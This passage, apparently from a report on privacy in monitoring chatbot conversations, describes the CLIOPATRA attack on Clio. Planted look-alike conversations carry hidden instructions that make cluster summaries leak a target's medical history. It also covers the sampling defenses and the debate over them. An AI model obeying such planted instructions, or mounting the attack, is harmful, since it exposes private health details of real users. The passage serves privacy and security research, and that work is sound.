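Better monitoring usually means keeping more private conversations, or sharing more information drawn from them. Even grouped summaries can reveal something about an individual. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) demonstrated this by attacking a local copy of Clio. If Clio discards clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, an attacker who knows a person's age, gender and one symptom can plant 49 conversations that resemble the one this person probably had. The planted text contains hidden instructions to include private details in the summary. If Clio groups the real conversation with the planted ones, the cluster is large enough to appear. In tests with invented medical chats, the attack revealed the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the extracted information was almost always correct.

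The attack would be much harder on the real system because each study uses only a sample of conversations. If a study included one conversation in 1,000, the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for what the attacker would gain. It also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and the team failed. Annamalai and colleagues respond that this audit did not consider attackers who plant conversations, and that outside researchers and their acquaintances would know more about a study than the public does. They favor systems with mathematical privacy guarantees, but Tamkin and colleagues consider such guarantees difficult to apply to written summaries.

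After the pilot, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster. That protects people in small groups, but makes it harder to find a fault that affects only a small group.

Checking whether a chatbot treats immigrants worse raises a similar conflict. To compare the answers that real immigrants and citizens get, the provider must first work out who is an immigrant, and Anthropic deliberately keeps that information out of Claude's memory. The provider could instead take real requests for letters about deposits, remove identifying details, and build counterfactual pairs that differ only in whether the user mentions a recent move. This would show whether the move changes the answer without revealing where any user was born.
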